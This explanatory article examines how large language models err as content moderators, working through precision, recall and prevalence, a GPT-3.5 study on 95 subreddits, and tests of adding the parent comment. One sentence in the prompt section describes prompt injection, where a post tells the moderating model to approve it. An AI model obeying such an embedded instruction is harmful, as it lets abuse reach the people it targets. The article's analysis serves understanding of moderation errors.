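# Errors of large language models as content moderators: missed violations, wrongful flags and the effect of prompt context

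## How a language model moderates and how its errors are counted

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments may stay on an online platform. Large platforms split the job between human moderators and software. Since 2023, some of that software has used large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These models write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. The platform gives the model a written rule and a post, and the model answers whether the post breaks the rule.

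The model can err by letting through a post that breaks the rule (a missed violation, or false negative) or by flagging a post that the rule permits (a wrongful flag, or false positive). Which error is more common depends on the model, the wording of the rule and what else the platform includes in the prompt.

### What goes into the prompt

A general-purpose model has only its training and a single text, the prompt, to work with. For example, a gardening forum might have the rule "No insults aimed at other members". The prompt would contain that rule, the comment to judge ("Only an idiot prunes roses in July") and an instruction about the form of the answer, such as yes or no. The forum could also add context, such as the comment being answered. The reply insults a particular member if that earlier comment was "I did mine in July", but probably doesn't if it was "What did your grandfather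 always say about roses?" The model can't tell these cases apart unless the prompt includes the earlier comment.

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) includes the full prompt the researchers used to have GPT-3.5 moderate Reddit comments. The prompt tells the model that it is a "helpful content moderation assistant" for a named Reddit community, then gives the community's description of itself and a numbered list of its rules. The comment follows, with a request for five items: yes or no on removal, the text of any rules broken, their numbers, a rating from 1 to 5 of how badly the comment breaks them, and an explanation. The researchers set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, to zero so that the same prompt would produce the same answer.

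OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives more elaborate advice for a model that OpenAI trained further to apply any written policy a user supplies. The guide recommends that a policy have four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate, and a few short examples close to the line. It warns against words like "generally" and "usually", which can lead to wrongful flags. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) worked best, although the model can handle around 10,000.

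Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, use the title phrase for the practice of putting a platform's rules in a model's prompt. The practice is appealing because a platform can change its rules by editing a sentence. But the same flexibility makes the results sensitive to small changes. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, point to evidence that switching from paragraphs to bullet points can noticeably change a model's output. A rule in a prompt is also less binding than a rule in ordinary program code. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, note that instructions from the model's developer take priority over the platform's. And because the post sits in the same prompt as the rules, a user can include a sentence telling the model to approve it, a trick called prompt injection.

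Older moderation software learns from labelled examples instead of reading a written policy. Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity". Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective is a trained classifier, a program fitted to many comments that people have already labelled, so it has to infer the rule from those examples and can infer the wrong one. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that Perspective flagged harmless comments that named an identity, because most comments in the training data with words for race, religion or gender were labelled "toxic". To change the rule, the owner has to gather new labels and retrain the classifier.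 The classifier also ignores the conversation around a comment, so "Only an idiot prunes roses in July" gets the same score under either of the two earlier comments. However, classifiers are faster and cheaper to run than language models, and sometimes more accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the company's policy-reading model.

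### OpenAI's 2023 proposal and the end of Perspective

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 15, 2023) brought the idea of moderating by prompt to a wide public. It describes a loop in which policy experts write a policy and label a small number of examples, called a golden set. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choice, look for ambiguity in the policy, rewrite it and run the examples again. Once they are satisfied, GPT-4 can apply the policy to real posts, or its labels can be used to train a smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI said this would cut the time for a policy change from months to hours and spare human moderators some of the strain of reading abuse. It also warned of biases from training and wanted people to keep checking the results.

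In this loop, experts treat a disagreement with GPT-4 as a possible fault in the policy's wording, which is often fair. But they reword the policy until GPT-4 agrees with them on a small set of examples, and that agreement may not hold for new posts that look different.

Language models had been used in moderation before OpenAI's August post. In March 2023 Discord (2023) started an experiment, on a limited number of servers, in which OpenAI's technology alerted moderators to messages that might break a server's rules. Researchers had tried the older GPT-3 on hate speech as early as 2021. The August post added a general method that anyone with access to OpenAI's models could follow. In some domains, OpenAI has since come to use small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth a closer look, and a slower model then applies the written policy to it.

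Perspective will close permanently after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. In February 2021, Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 research papers that use or study it. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known test set with a later version, about 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Nobody will be able to rerun such checks after the shutdown, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text.

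### Four outcomes and what to compute from them

Suppose a model judges 100 posts, of which 20 really do break the rule. The counts here are invented.

| | Violating posts (20) | Permitted posts (80) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flags (16)** | 12 correct flags | 4 wrongful flags |
| **Model lets through (84)** | 8 missed violations | 76 correct passes |

The usual measures, which Google sets out in its teaching material for developers, all come from these four cells:

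- Recall is the share of violating posts that the model flags: 12 / (12 + 8) = 60%.
- Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct: 12 / (12 + 4) = 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the model flags: 4 / (4 + 76) = 5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the worse of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

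Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 88%, but a model that never flagged anything would score 80%.

Studies of moderation also often report the error split, which is the share of errors of each type. The model made 12 errors, 8 of them missed violations and 4 of them wrongful flags, so its split is 67% to 33%. The split shows which type of error is more common, not how often the model fails. A third of this model's errors are wrongful flags, but it wrongly flags only one in twenty permitted posts. A second model with 2 missed violations and 1 wrongful flag would have the same split and a quarter of the errors.

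The split between missed violations and wrongful flags also depends on the mix of posts, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. On a balanced set of 100 violating and 100 permitted posts, the first model, at the same error rates, would miss 40 violations and wrongly flag 5 permitted posts, so missed violations would now make up 89% of its errors. Kumar and colleagues used balanced sets. On most real platforms violations are rare, which makes wrongful flags a larger share of the errors and lowers precision. An error split is therefore hard to interpret unless the make-up of the test set is reported with it.

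### What a threshold does

Software that returns a score needs a cut-off, or threshold, above which a post counts as flagged. Say the 12 correct and 4 wrongful flags in the example came from a threshold of 0.7. Moving it might give something like this (again invented):

| Threshold | Missed violations | Wrongful flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 16 | 85% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 4 | 60% | 75% |
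| 0.9 | 11 | 1 | 45% | 90% |

Raising the threshold reduces wrongful flags but increases missed violations, and lowering it does the reverse. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 both produce 12 errors and 88% accuracy, but missed violations make up 67% of the errors at 0.7 and 92% at 0.9. Comparing the two settings on accuracy alone would not show this difference.

People choose different cut-offs. A Coral Project plugin for news sites' comment sections rejects comments that score above 0.8 on Perspective by default. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used a cut-off of 0.7 when they tested Perspective on slurs. There is no natural cut-off, because the score doesn't measure anything outside the software. Hartmann and colleagues explain that a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the comment is worse than one at 0.6 by any particular amount.

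A language model that answers yes or no has no adjustable threshold. Its operator can make it stricter or laxer only by rewording the prompt, which has less predictable effects. Asking for a rating, such as the 1-to-5 scale in the Reddit prompt, lets the operator set a crude threshold. Some guard models (language models fine-tuned to sort content into safe and unsafe) also allow a threshold because they output a probability that the answer is "yes".

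### Who pays for an error, and who decides that it is one

A missed violation harms the person the abuse targets and anyone else who reads it. Hartmann and colleagues list damage to mental health, violence against marginalised groups and the suppression of marginalised voices among the consequences of online abuse. A wrongful flag harms the speaker, who loses a post that broke no rule. The people wrongly flagged are often the same people whom abuse targets. Chance and Chang study reclaimed slurs, which are words of abuse that the targeted group has adopted with pride or affection, and point out that a system that misclassifies them silences the speech moderation is meant to protect.

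The harm from a wrongful flag depends on what happens next. In Discord's experiment, a flag sent an alert to a human moderator, so a wrongful one might waste a minute of that person's time, whereas the Coral plugin rejects the comment. F1 gives a missed violation and a wrongful flag equal weight in either case, which is a moral judgment even if nobody intended it. Google advises favouring recall where misses do more harm, and precision or the false-positive rate where false alarms do, but a platform still has to decide whose interests matter more.

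All of these figures also assume that researchers know which 20 of the 100 posts break the rule. For this they rely on reference labels, the human judgments against which they score a model's verdicts. For Reddit comments, Kumar and colleagues took these labels from moderators' decisions, counting removed comments as violating and the rest as permitted. This is sensible, but a violating comment that no moderator noticed also counts as permitted, so a model that correctly flags it is scored as wrong.

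Labels made specially for research also have problems. Among the studies summarised on Jigsaw's *Research* page, one found that raters' own identities affect how they label comments about identity, and another found that a significant share of labels can flip when raters don't see the surrounding conversation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas its raters' instructions let either one suffice. Chance and Chang used posts that at least five members of the affected community had each labelled. Those annotators sometimes disagreed, so the researchers had to choose a rule for combining their answers before they could judge whether a model was wrong. Palla and colleagues observe that relabelling old data is often impractical when a platform revises its guidelines, so a model may be tested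 on a rule that no longer exists.

Professional moderators also make mistakes, even with a written policy. In *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, Boicel (2024) describes a case in which Meta removed an Instagram post that displayed Arabic slurs for gay men. The poster, who identified as Arab, had not meant to stir up hatred, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal. A researcher who used Meta's first decision as the reference label would have counted a missed violation if a model left the post up and a correct flag if it repeated Meta's error.

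## GPT-3.5 enforcing the rules of 95 Reddit communities

Reddit has thousands of discussion communities called subreddits. Volunteers moderate each one and write its rules, so a comment that is fine in one community may break a rule in another. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, the rules of 95 subreddits and compared its verdicts with the moderators' decisions. Models have improved a lot since then, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the experiment is still useful because the same model looked far too lenient in one test and far too strict in another.

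### A thousand comments from each community

The removed comments came from a collection that Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues built for a 2018 study of Reddit's norms. It holds 2.8 million comments that the moderators of 100 large subreddits removed over ten months in 2016 and 2017. Five of those subreddits had since disappeared. Kumar and colleagues drew 500 removed comments from each of the other 95, along with 500 comments from the same period that had stayed up.

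GPT-3.5 received each comment without the post under discussion or the rest of the conversation. The rules in the prompt came from Reddit's API, so the model probably applied 2023 rules to comments from 2016.

In the median community, GPT-3.5 agreed with the moderators on 63.7% of comments. Median precision was 83% and median recall 39.8%. A flag was usually right, but the model let through three out of every five comments that moderators had removed. Across all communities, 86.9% of its errors were missed violations and 13.1% were wrongful flags. (These figures are for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The March version flagged more.)

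### Why the results varied so much

The researchers looked more closely at three communities: one where the model did best, one in the middle and one where it did worst.

| Community | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/movies | 81% | 95% | 68% |
| r/IAmA (people answer questions about themselves) | 64% | 84% | 37% |
| r/askscience | 38% | 87% | 11% |

On r/askscience, GPT-3.5 missed about eight in nine of the comments that moderators had removed, a recall of 11%. This is more informative than its accuracy, which Kumar and colleagues describe as worse than a coin toss. With 500 removed and 500 kept comments, that recall and a precision of 87% would give an accuracy of about 55%. The reported accuracy, recall and precision are consistent only if roughly two thirds of the comments were removed ones.

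r/askscience and r/AskHistorians, where accuracy was also very low, both exist so that people can get answers from experts. One r/AskHistorians rule, which Kolla and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Mod*, use as an example, bans speculative or anecdotal answers. A polite, well-written comment can break that rule. To notice, a moderator has to know what the question was and something about the history. GPT-3.5 saw only the answer.

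*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), a study of how Reddit moderators decide, explains that written rules rarely capture moderators' criteria in full, and that two communities can share a rule such as "Be civil" but differ on which comments break it. So even a model that applied every written rule perfectly would disagree with the moderators on some comments.

The opposite problem appeared in r/NSFW_GIF, a community for sharing pornographic images, where 68% of the errors were wrongful flags. The model often flagged comments for being sexual, though Kumar and colleagues point out that the community wants sexual content. The prompt included the community's name and description, which gave the model some indication of this. The model seems to have applied a general idea of what is inappropriate online instead of the rules it was given.

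### Rewording the prompt changed little

Kumar and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt on the same three communities. A full run on all 95 cost around $200. One version added Reddit's site-wide etiquette rules. The other added the sentence "Let's think step by step", which often improves a model's answers on reasoning problems.

Neither change made much difference. On r/movies, the etiquette rules raised recall from 68% to 72% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%. On r/askscience, both changes raised precision from 87% to 95% and left recall at 11%. The model flagged so few comments there that, with 500 removed comments in the set, wrongful flags would have fallen only from about eight to about three, though the researchers call the gain meaningful. *The Gray Area* (2026) gave newer models a subreddit's description and rules in much the same way. It compared eleven prompts on four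 open models and found that the wording mattered less for larger models.

Google's Gemini Pro, tested on the same three communities, did almost exactly as well as GPT-3.5. But all twelve of its figures are identical to those for GPT-3.5 with the step-by-step prompt, so one of the two columns may be a copying mistake. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the errors aren't peculiar to one company's model.

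Of the rules that forbid a behaviour, the model cited 87% at least once when flagging content, compared with 77% of the rules that tell people what to do and 71% of the rules about format. The researchers suggest that moderators might phrase rules as prohibitions if they want a model to enforce them. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it by writing the same rule both ways. Commenters may break prohibitions more often, which could also explain the difference. The model's citations were wrong about equally often whatever the type of rule (16% to 19% of the time).

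### When only 2% of comments are removed

To test GPT-3.5 on a realistic mix of comments, Kumar and colleagues collected comments from the same subreddits as people posted them between November 11 and December 18, 2023, then checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. The removal rate averaged 2% and ranged from 0.2% in r/CFB, a college football community, to 15.7% in r/legaladvice. For the 62 communities with enough comments, GPT-3.5 then judged samples that kept each community's real removal rate.

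Average recall fell from 43% to 29%, and average precision fell from 83% to 6.2%. For every removed comment it flagged, the model now also flagged about 15 that moderators had left up. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, but a model that never flagged anything would have scored about 98%.

Arithmetic explains most of the fall in precision. In the balanced test, the median recall of 39.8% means the model caught 199 of 500 removed comments and missed 301. If those 199 were 83% of its flags, it made about 240 flags, of which 41 were wrongful. With 500 permitted comments in the test, that is a false-positive rate of 8.2%.

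If the model made errors at the same rates but only 20 comments in 1,000 broke a rule, it would catch 8 of them and miss 12. It would also flag 8.2% of the 980 permitted comments, or about 80, so only 8 of its roughly 88 flags would be correct.

| Per 1,000 comments | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Missed violations as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test, from the medians | 199 | 301 | 41 | 83% | 88% |
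| Same rates, 2% violating | 8 | 12 | 80 | 9% | 13% |
| Live test, from the averages | 6 | 14 | 88 | 6% | 14% |

These counts are illustrative. The median recall and median precision probably come from different communities, so the first row need not match any single community. Still, the share of its errors that are missed violations is close to the 87.8% reported for the median community.

The general formula, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p* (the share of comments that break a rule), is:

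precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If GPT-3.5 kept the error rates it had on balanced data, its precision would be about 1% at r/CFB's removal rate and 48% at r/legaladvice's. Missed violations and wrongful flags would be equally common if about 12% of comments broke a rule. Below that share, most errors would be wrongful flags.

On live comments, most of GPT-3.5's errors are already wrongful flags, and rewording the prompt so that the model flags more would probably add to them. Anyone who uses a balanced test to adjust the prompt may make that change, because the balanced result makes the model look too lenient.

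The change in mix alone would lower precision to about 9%. The rest of the fall, to 6.2%, comes mainly from the lower recall. Recall doesn't depend on how rare violations are, so the live violations must have been harder to spot. The reason is unclear, but it can't be outdated rules, since the live comments and the rules both dated from 2023. The false-positive rate hardly changed, and the live averages imply it was about 9%.

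### Rereading the errors on r/worldnews

All of these figures treat the moderators' decisions as correct. To check how often they were, two raters read the 244 comments on which GPT-3.5 and the moderators of r/worldnews disagreed. r/worldnews is a news community with 33 million subscribers and only three rules for comments, two about personal attacks and hate speech and one about memes. About a third of the 244 errors were wrongful flags and the rest were missed violations. The raters assigned each error a cause and agreed closely with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

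| Wrongful flags | Share | Missed violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 48% | Missed an attack | 49% |
| Mistaken for an attack | 17% | Sarcasm | 21% |
| Mistaken for a generalization | 14% | Model was right | 16% |
| Mistaken for hate speech | 8% | Missed an attack on a third person | 8% |
| Sarcasm | 8% | Low-effort comment | 4% |

The raters agreed with almost half of the model's wrongful flags. One of the comments in those cases read "Lol you're a fucking idiot", which plainly breaks the rule against personal attacks. The moderators had left it up, perhaps because none of them saw it.

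Other wrongful flags were real mistakes. One commenter sarcastically asked another whether he knew of any businessmen besides his "Jew Boogeyman". The commenter was defending Jewish people from a stereotype, but GPT-3.5 flagged the comment as hate speech.

Among the missed violations, the raters sided with the model in 16% of cases, because they couldn't see why the moderators had removed the comment. This supports the model less strongly than the 48% does, because the moderators may have had a reason that only made sense in the conversation.

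Kumar and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from missing context. That explanation fits the wrongful flags better than the missed violations. Attacks are the largest group of missed violations, and some of them could be recognized without context. In one, a commenter arguing about free speech calls the other person "you moron." The researchers say it isn't clear why the model let this through. When they later showed GPT-3.5 the comment being answered, this corrected far more wrongful flags than missed violations.

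If the raters were right, about 65 of the 244 errors, just over a quarter, were made by the moderators rather than the model. But the raters reread only the cases where the model and the moderators disagreed, so an insult that both had let through still counted as a correct pass. This review could therefore raise the model's score but not lower it.

### What the 6.2% really measures

The same problem is much bigger in the live test, because nearly all the "permitted" comments there are comments that nobody removed. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated how many violations Reddit's moderators miss. They trained classifiers to pick out comments that might break one of eight norms shared by nearly all large subreddits, such as rules against personal attacks and bigotry. Crowd workers then checked a sample of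 those comments. Moderators had removed only about one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and about one in ten in December 2020.

Crossmod, an earlier moderation tool, shows how far this can distort precision. It is a set of classifiers trained on past removals in many subreddits. For *Crossmod* (Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues, 2019), four moderators reviewed comments from two very large subreddits after the tool had scored them. They said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, yet 98.3% of these were still online. Almost all of Crossmod's flags would have counted as wrongful if they had been scored against what moderators had actually removed.

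Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that precision is a poor measure for live moderation on Reddit. They are right that 6.2% is too low, but that doesn't mean 95% of GPT-3.5's flags were also correct. Unlike GPT-3.5, Crossmod had learned from moderators' decisions. Moderators may also be stricter when asked about a comment than when they come across it during routine moderation.

The other studies allow a rough estimate of the model's true precision. Park and colleagues found that a little over 4% of the comments left online in December 2020 broke one of the shared norms. If this still held in 2023, about 43 of the 980 comments that moderators left up in the example would be violations. The model flagged about 88 of the 980. If it flagged 29% of the overlooked violations, the same rate as for removed comments, its true precision would be around 20%. If it flagged all of them, precision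 would be just over 50%. The r/worldnews raters' 48% also gives a precision of about 50%, though it comes from a single community and older comments.

So the true figure may be between a fifth and a half. Park and colleagues didn't count comments that break only a local rule, and including them would raise the figure. Even so, at least half of GPT-3.5's flags in the live test were probably wrong.

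Kumar and colleagues also compare GPT-3.5's accuracy of 64% with Crossmod's 86%. Crossmod's figure comes from a different test, which covered two subreddits and used moderators who reviewed comments for the study. But learning from past removals plausibly helps, because removals reflect unwritten criteria as well as written ones. *SLM-Mod* (2024) similarly found that small language models fine-tuned for Reddit moderation did better than larger models that worked from a prompt. Some of the small models also did well on communities they had not been trained on.

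### A smaller test with known violations

Kolla and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 without relying on moderators' removals. They gave it 744 posts and the rules of several subreddits. Of these posts, 600 were popular ones that were still up, and 144 broke a rule. The researchers found 36 of the rule-breaking posts on Reddit, wrote 47 themselves and edited 61 that ChatGPT had drafted. They chose violations that a simple keyword filter would not catch.

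The model flagged 62 of the 144 violating posts (43.1%) and 46 of the 600 permitted ones (7.7%). These rates are close to the 39.8% and 8.2% from the balanced test, even though the posts and the source of the labels were different. However, with 19% of the posts violating, missed violations made up only 64% of the errors, compared with 88% in the balanced example.

GPT-3.5 did best when a particular phrase revealed the violation. It caught a "what if" question on r/AskHistorians, which bans hypotheticals, and it recognised homework questions on r/askscience when they contained words like "school" or "assignment". It did worse when it had to infer what the writer thought. Users of r/changemyview must post an opinion they hold themselves and explain their reasons, but the model approved a post about a friend's belief that running is the best exercise, even though the writer had seen better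 results from weights.

Asking GPT-3.5 to first summarise the rules or define their terms did not consistently improve its performance. The model could define a "neutral stance" correctly and still fail to identify one. When Kolla and colleagues asked how confident it was in a verdict, it often reversed it without giving a new reason.

### Reddit's own version

Reddit now offers this kind of moderation itself. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced a tool that uses language models to judge whether a post or comment matches the intent of a community's rule. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities. Today's models should make far fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but when violations are rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of flags wrong. If 2% of comments break a rule, and a model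 catches all of them but also flags 2% of the rest, about half of its flags will be wrong.

According to Android Authority (2026), moderators can set Rules Hub to remove suspected violations automatically or hold them for review. Reddit says the tool isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

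## Showing the model the comment being answered

In both Reddit tests, GPT-3.5 judged each comment without seeing the conversation around it. Kumar and colleagues then retested the comments it had misjudged in the live test, this time including the parent comment (the one each was replying to). GPT-3.5 corrected 35% of the errors. It corrected 40% of the wrongful flags but only 6% of the missed violations.

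### The retest

The live test had produced 8,859 errors. In 4,131 of them (47%) the comment was a reply to another comment, and these were the ones the researchers retested. The new prompt gives the same rules and asks for the same five items as the original. Only the text to judge and the question differ:

| | Original prompt | Prompt with the parent comment |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One comment | A "comment tree" of two comments, numbered 1 and 2 |
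| Question | Would you remove this comment? | Would you remove comment 2? |

The new prompt doesn't indicate that comment 2 answers comment 1, or specify what the model should do with comment 1. GPT-3.5 had to infer this from the word "tree" and the numbering.

Kumar and colleagues don't say how many of the 4,131 errors were wrongful flags, but their percentages imply an answer. If *w* is the share of wrongful flags, then 0.40*w* + 0.06(1 − *w*) = 0.35, which makes *w* about 85%. (Rounding in the published figures allows anything from 82% to 88%.)

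| | Retested | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags | about 3,520 | about 1,410 |
| Missed violations | about 610 | about 36 |

The 35% figure mostly reflects wrongful flags, which are the more common error when few comments break a rule. In the balanced test, 87% of the errors were missed violations. If each type's correction rate stayed the same in that test, showing the model the parent comment would fix only about 10% of the errors.

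The other 53% of the live errors had no parent comment to add, so adding the parent corrected about 16% of all the live errors. Adding the post under discussion might have helped with the rest, but the researchers didn't try it.

### Why the parent might clear a reply more often than convict it

Kumar and colleagues don't describe the comments that GPT-3.5 corrected, so this explanation is an interpretation. A comment that the model flags usually contains something that looks bad, such as a slur or a hostile phrase. The parent comment can show that it is harmless, for example because the commenter is quoting the phrase to object to it or carrying on a joke. In the r/worldnews example, "Jew Boogeyman" looks like an attack until one sees the stereotype that the commenter is mocking.

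Many missed violations have little to do with the parent comment. "You moron" is an insult whatever came before it, so including the parent adds no evidence that would help a model that missed it. The parent reveals a violation only if the offence depends on the exchange, as with the remark about idiots who prune roses in July.

The longer prompt, with two comments in it, may simply have made GPT-3.5 less likely to flag anything. That would explain the figures equally well, because it would also correct many wrongful flags and hardly any missed violations. Repeating the test with a random comment in place of the parent would check this, but Kumar and colleagues didn't do that.

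### The correct verdicts that nobody retested

A bigger problem with the design is that the retest included only verdicts that were wrong. Because the model could only answer yes or no, any change of answer counted as a correction. The study therefore can't show how many correct verdicts would have become wrong if the model had seen the parent comment.

That number could matter more than the corrections, because correct verdicts are so much more common. Take the 1,000 live comments from the previous section, of which GPT-3.5 caught 6 violations, missed 14, wrongly flagged 88 permitted comments and correctly passed 892. Suppose that all of them are replies, and that the parent changes wrong verdicts at the rates Kumar and colleagues found. The result then depends on what happens to the correct ones:

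| Per 1,000 comments | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parent shown | 6 | 88 | 6% |
| Parent shown, correct verdicts unaffected | 7 | 53 | 11% |
| Parent shown, correct verdicts change at the same rates | 4 | 106 | 4% |

In the last row, the model drops 40% of its correct flags and newly flags 6% of the comments it had correctly passed. That 6% is about 54 comments, more than the 35 wrongful flags removed by showing the parent comment. The true result is probably somewhere between the two rows, but the study doesn't show where.

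The reference labels are another reason to doubt the 1,410 "corrections". The previous section estimated that between a fifth and a half of GPT-3.5's live flags may have been right, even though moderators had removed very few of those comments. Some of the corrections were therefore probably real violations that the model stopped flagging.

The tests of the two additions from the previous section, the site-wide rules and "Let's think step by step", were fairer because they included comments that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly.

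| | Original prompt | Site-wide rules added | "Step by step" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/movies, precision | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| r/movies, recall | 68% | 72% | 70% |
| r/IAmA, precision | 84% | 82% | 78% |
| r/IAmA, recall | 37% | 40% | 38% |
| r/askscience, precision | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| r/askscience, recall | 11% | 11% | 11% |

On r/movies, adding the site-wide rules helped GPT-3.5 catch about 20 more of the 500 removed comments, but it also wrongly flagged about 13 more of the 500 permitted ones. Retesting only the missed violations would have shown the gain but not the wrongful flags. Neither addition gives the model any information about the particular comment, which may be why both had so little effect. Their effects can't be compared directly with the 35%, because that figure leaves out any new errors.

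### How much the parent changes human judgments

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had asked the same question about people and older classifiers. They gave 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. Three people in each group judged each comment.

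The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%). Raters who saw the context judged nine of these toxic and four non-toxic. The reply "Pigs Are People Too" seemed toxic only to raters who saw the question it answered, "But what if the user is a lesbian?" "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" looked toxic without context, but the writer was asking how people might misread an emblem with a flame above a gay pride symbol.

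Context changed these judgements at rates similar to those for GPT-3.5's errors. Of the 11 comments that looked toxic alone, 4 (36%) looked harmless in context, and of the 239 that looked harmless alone, 9 (4%) looked toxic in context. The corresponding rates for GPT-3.5's errors were 40% and 6%. Unlike with GPT-3.5, more comments changed from harmless to toxic than the reverse, but only because far more looked harmless to begin with.

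With so few comments, this may be a coincidence. Two groups of three people would sometimes disagree even about the same text, and that alone would reverse a larger share of the rarer label's judgments. A larger sample gives better evidence on the direction of the effect. Workers who saw the context called 151 of 10,000 comments toxic, while others who judged a different 10,000 without it called 59 toxic.

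Pavlopoulos and colleagues then gave the parent comment to several classifiers and found no evidence that it helped. They measured how often a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Adding the parent's text raised this from 79% to 82% for Perspective, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. They also tried two ways of adding it to BERT, an older Google language model. The score fell slightly when BERT had learned from labels given without context, and rose slightly when the labels had been given with context. The researchers suggest that comments whose meaning depends on context were too rare for the classifiers to learn from, or to affect the score much. Each test contained only about 30 toxic comments, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

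Kumar and colleagues present their 35% as a sign that language models can use context where older models struggled. They may be right, but the two experiments measured different things. Pavlopoulos and colleagues scored the classifiers on all comments, and an average over all comments could hide a large improvement on a small group of errors. Trained classifiers can also benefit from context. Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matters*, tested four kinds on pairs of tweets and found substantial improvements from adding information about the parent tweet and the account behind it.

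### Newer models with the conversation in the prompt

Most systems that detect toxicity or hate speech still judge comments one at a time, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026). Two large experiments from 2026 tested how added context affects newer models. Both include comments that the model judged correctly without context, so they can detect cases where context makes a correct judgment wrong, which Kumar and colleagues' retest couldn't.

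For *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) took Reddit comments that moderators had publicly said broke a particular rule and paired each with a comment from the same discussion that had drawn no such response. The test set has 2,834 pairs from 1,989 communities. The researchers gave models the community's rules and asked them to pick the one the comment broke or answer that it broke none. They then added context in stages: the thread above the comment, the original post, labels showing who wrote what, and any images.

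Adding all of this context improved GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, only slightly. With high reasoning effort, it missed 59.1% of violations when it saw the comment alone and 57.4% with the full context. Its wrongful flags fell from 30.8% to 27.3% of permitted comments. That is about 48 fewer missed violations, a net reduction of 3%, and 99 fewer wrongful flags, a net reduction of 11%. Context again helped more with wrongful flags, but they fell by only about twice as many as missed violations did, compared with nearly forty times as many in GPT-3.5's retest.

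Adding the thread seemed to reduce mostly missed violations, while adding the post seemed to reduce mostly wrongful flags. The post may help because a model can't tell whether a comment is off topic without knowing the topic. The differences are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

The miss rates include violations that a model flagged under the wrong rule, so they are higher than the share of violations it failed to flag. In one example, a commenter accuses someone of working for Dell and calls him, or perhaps Dell, a "right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others, but the correct answer was the rule against accusing people of being paid shills. Kachwala and colleagues count this as an error, though a moderator who followed the model's advice would still have removed the comment.

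The results differed for the smallest model tested, Qwen3-VL-4B. With full context, its version without extended reasoning caught more violations but also wrongly flagged 35.7% of permitted comments, up from 24.9%.

Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a similar pattern in Claude Haiku 5.5, a current Anthropic model, when only the parent comment was added. The data are 980,520 replies from the comment sections of news sites. The prompt was clearer than the one for GPT-3.5 because it identified the parent comment as context and instructed the model to rate only the reply. Haiku rated 22.4% of the replies as toxic without the parent comment and 30.9% with it, whereas crowd raters had rated about 7.5% as toxic.

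| Full context or parent added | Violating comments missed | Permitted comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Reddit | 59.1% → 57.4% | 30.8% → 27.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Reddit | 75.9% → 67.4% | 24.9% → 35.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, news comments | 34.9% → 28.0% | 18.8% → 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, news comments | 25.5% → 25.0% | 23.2% → 26.4% |

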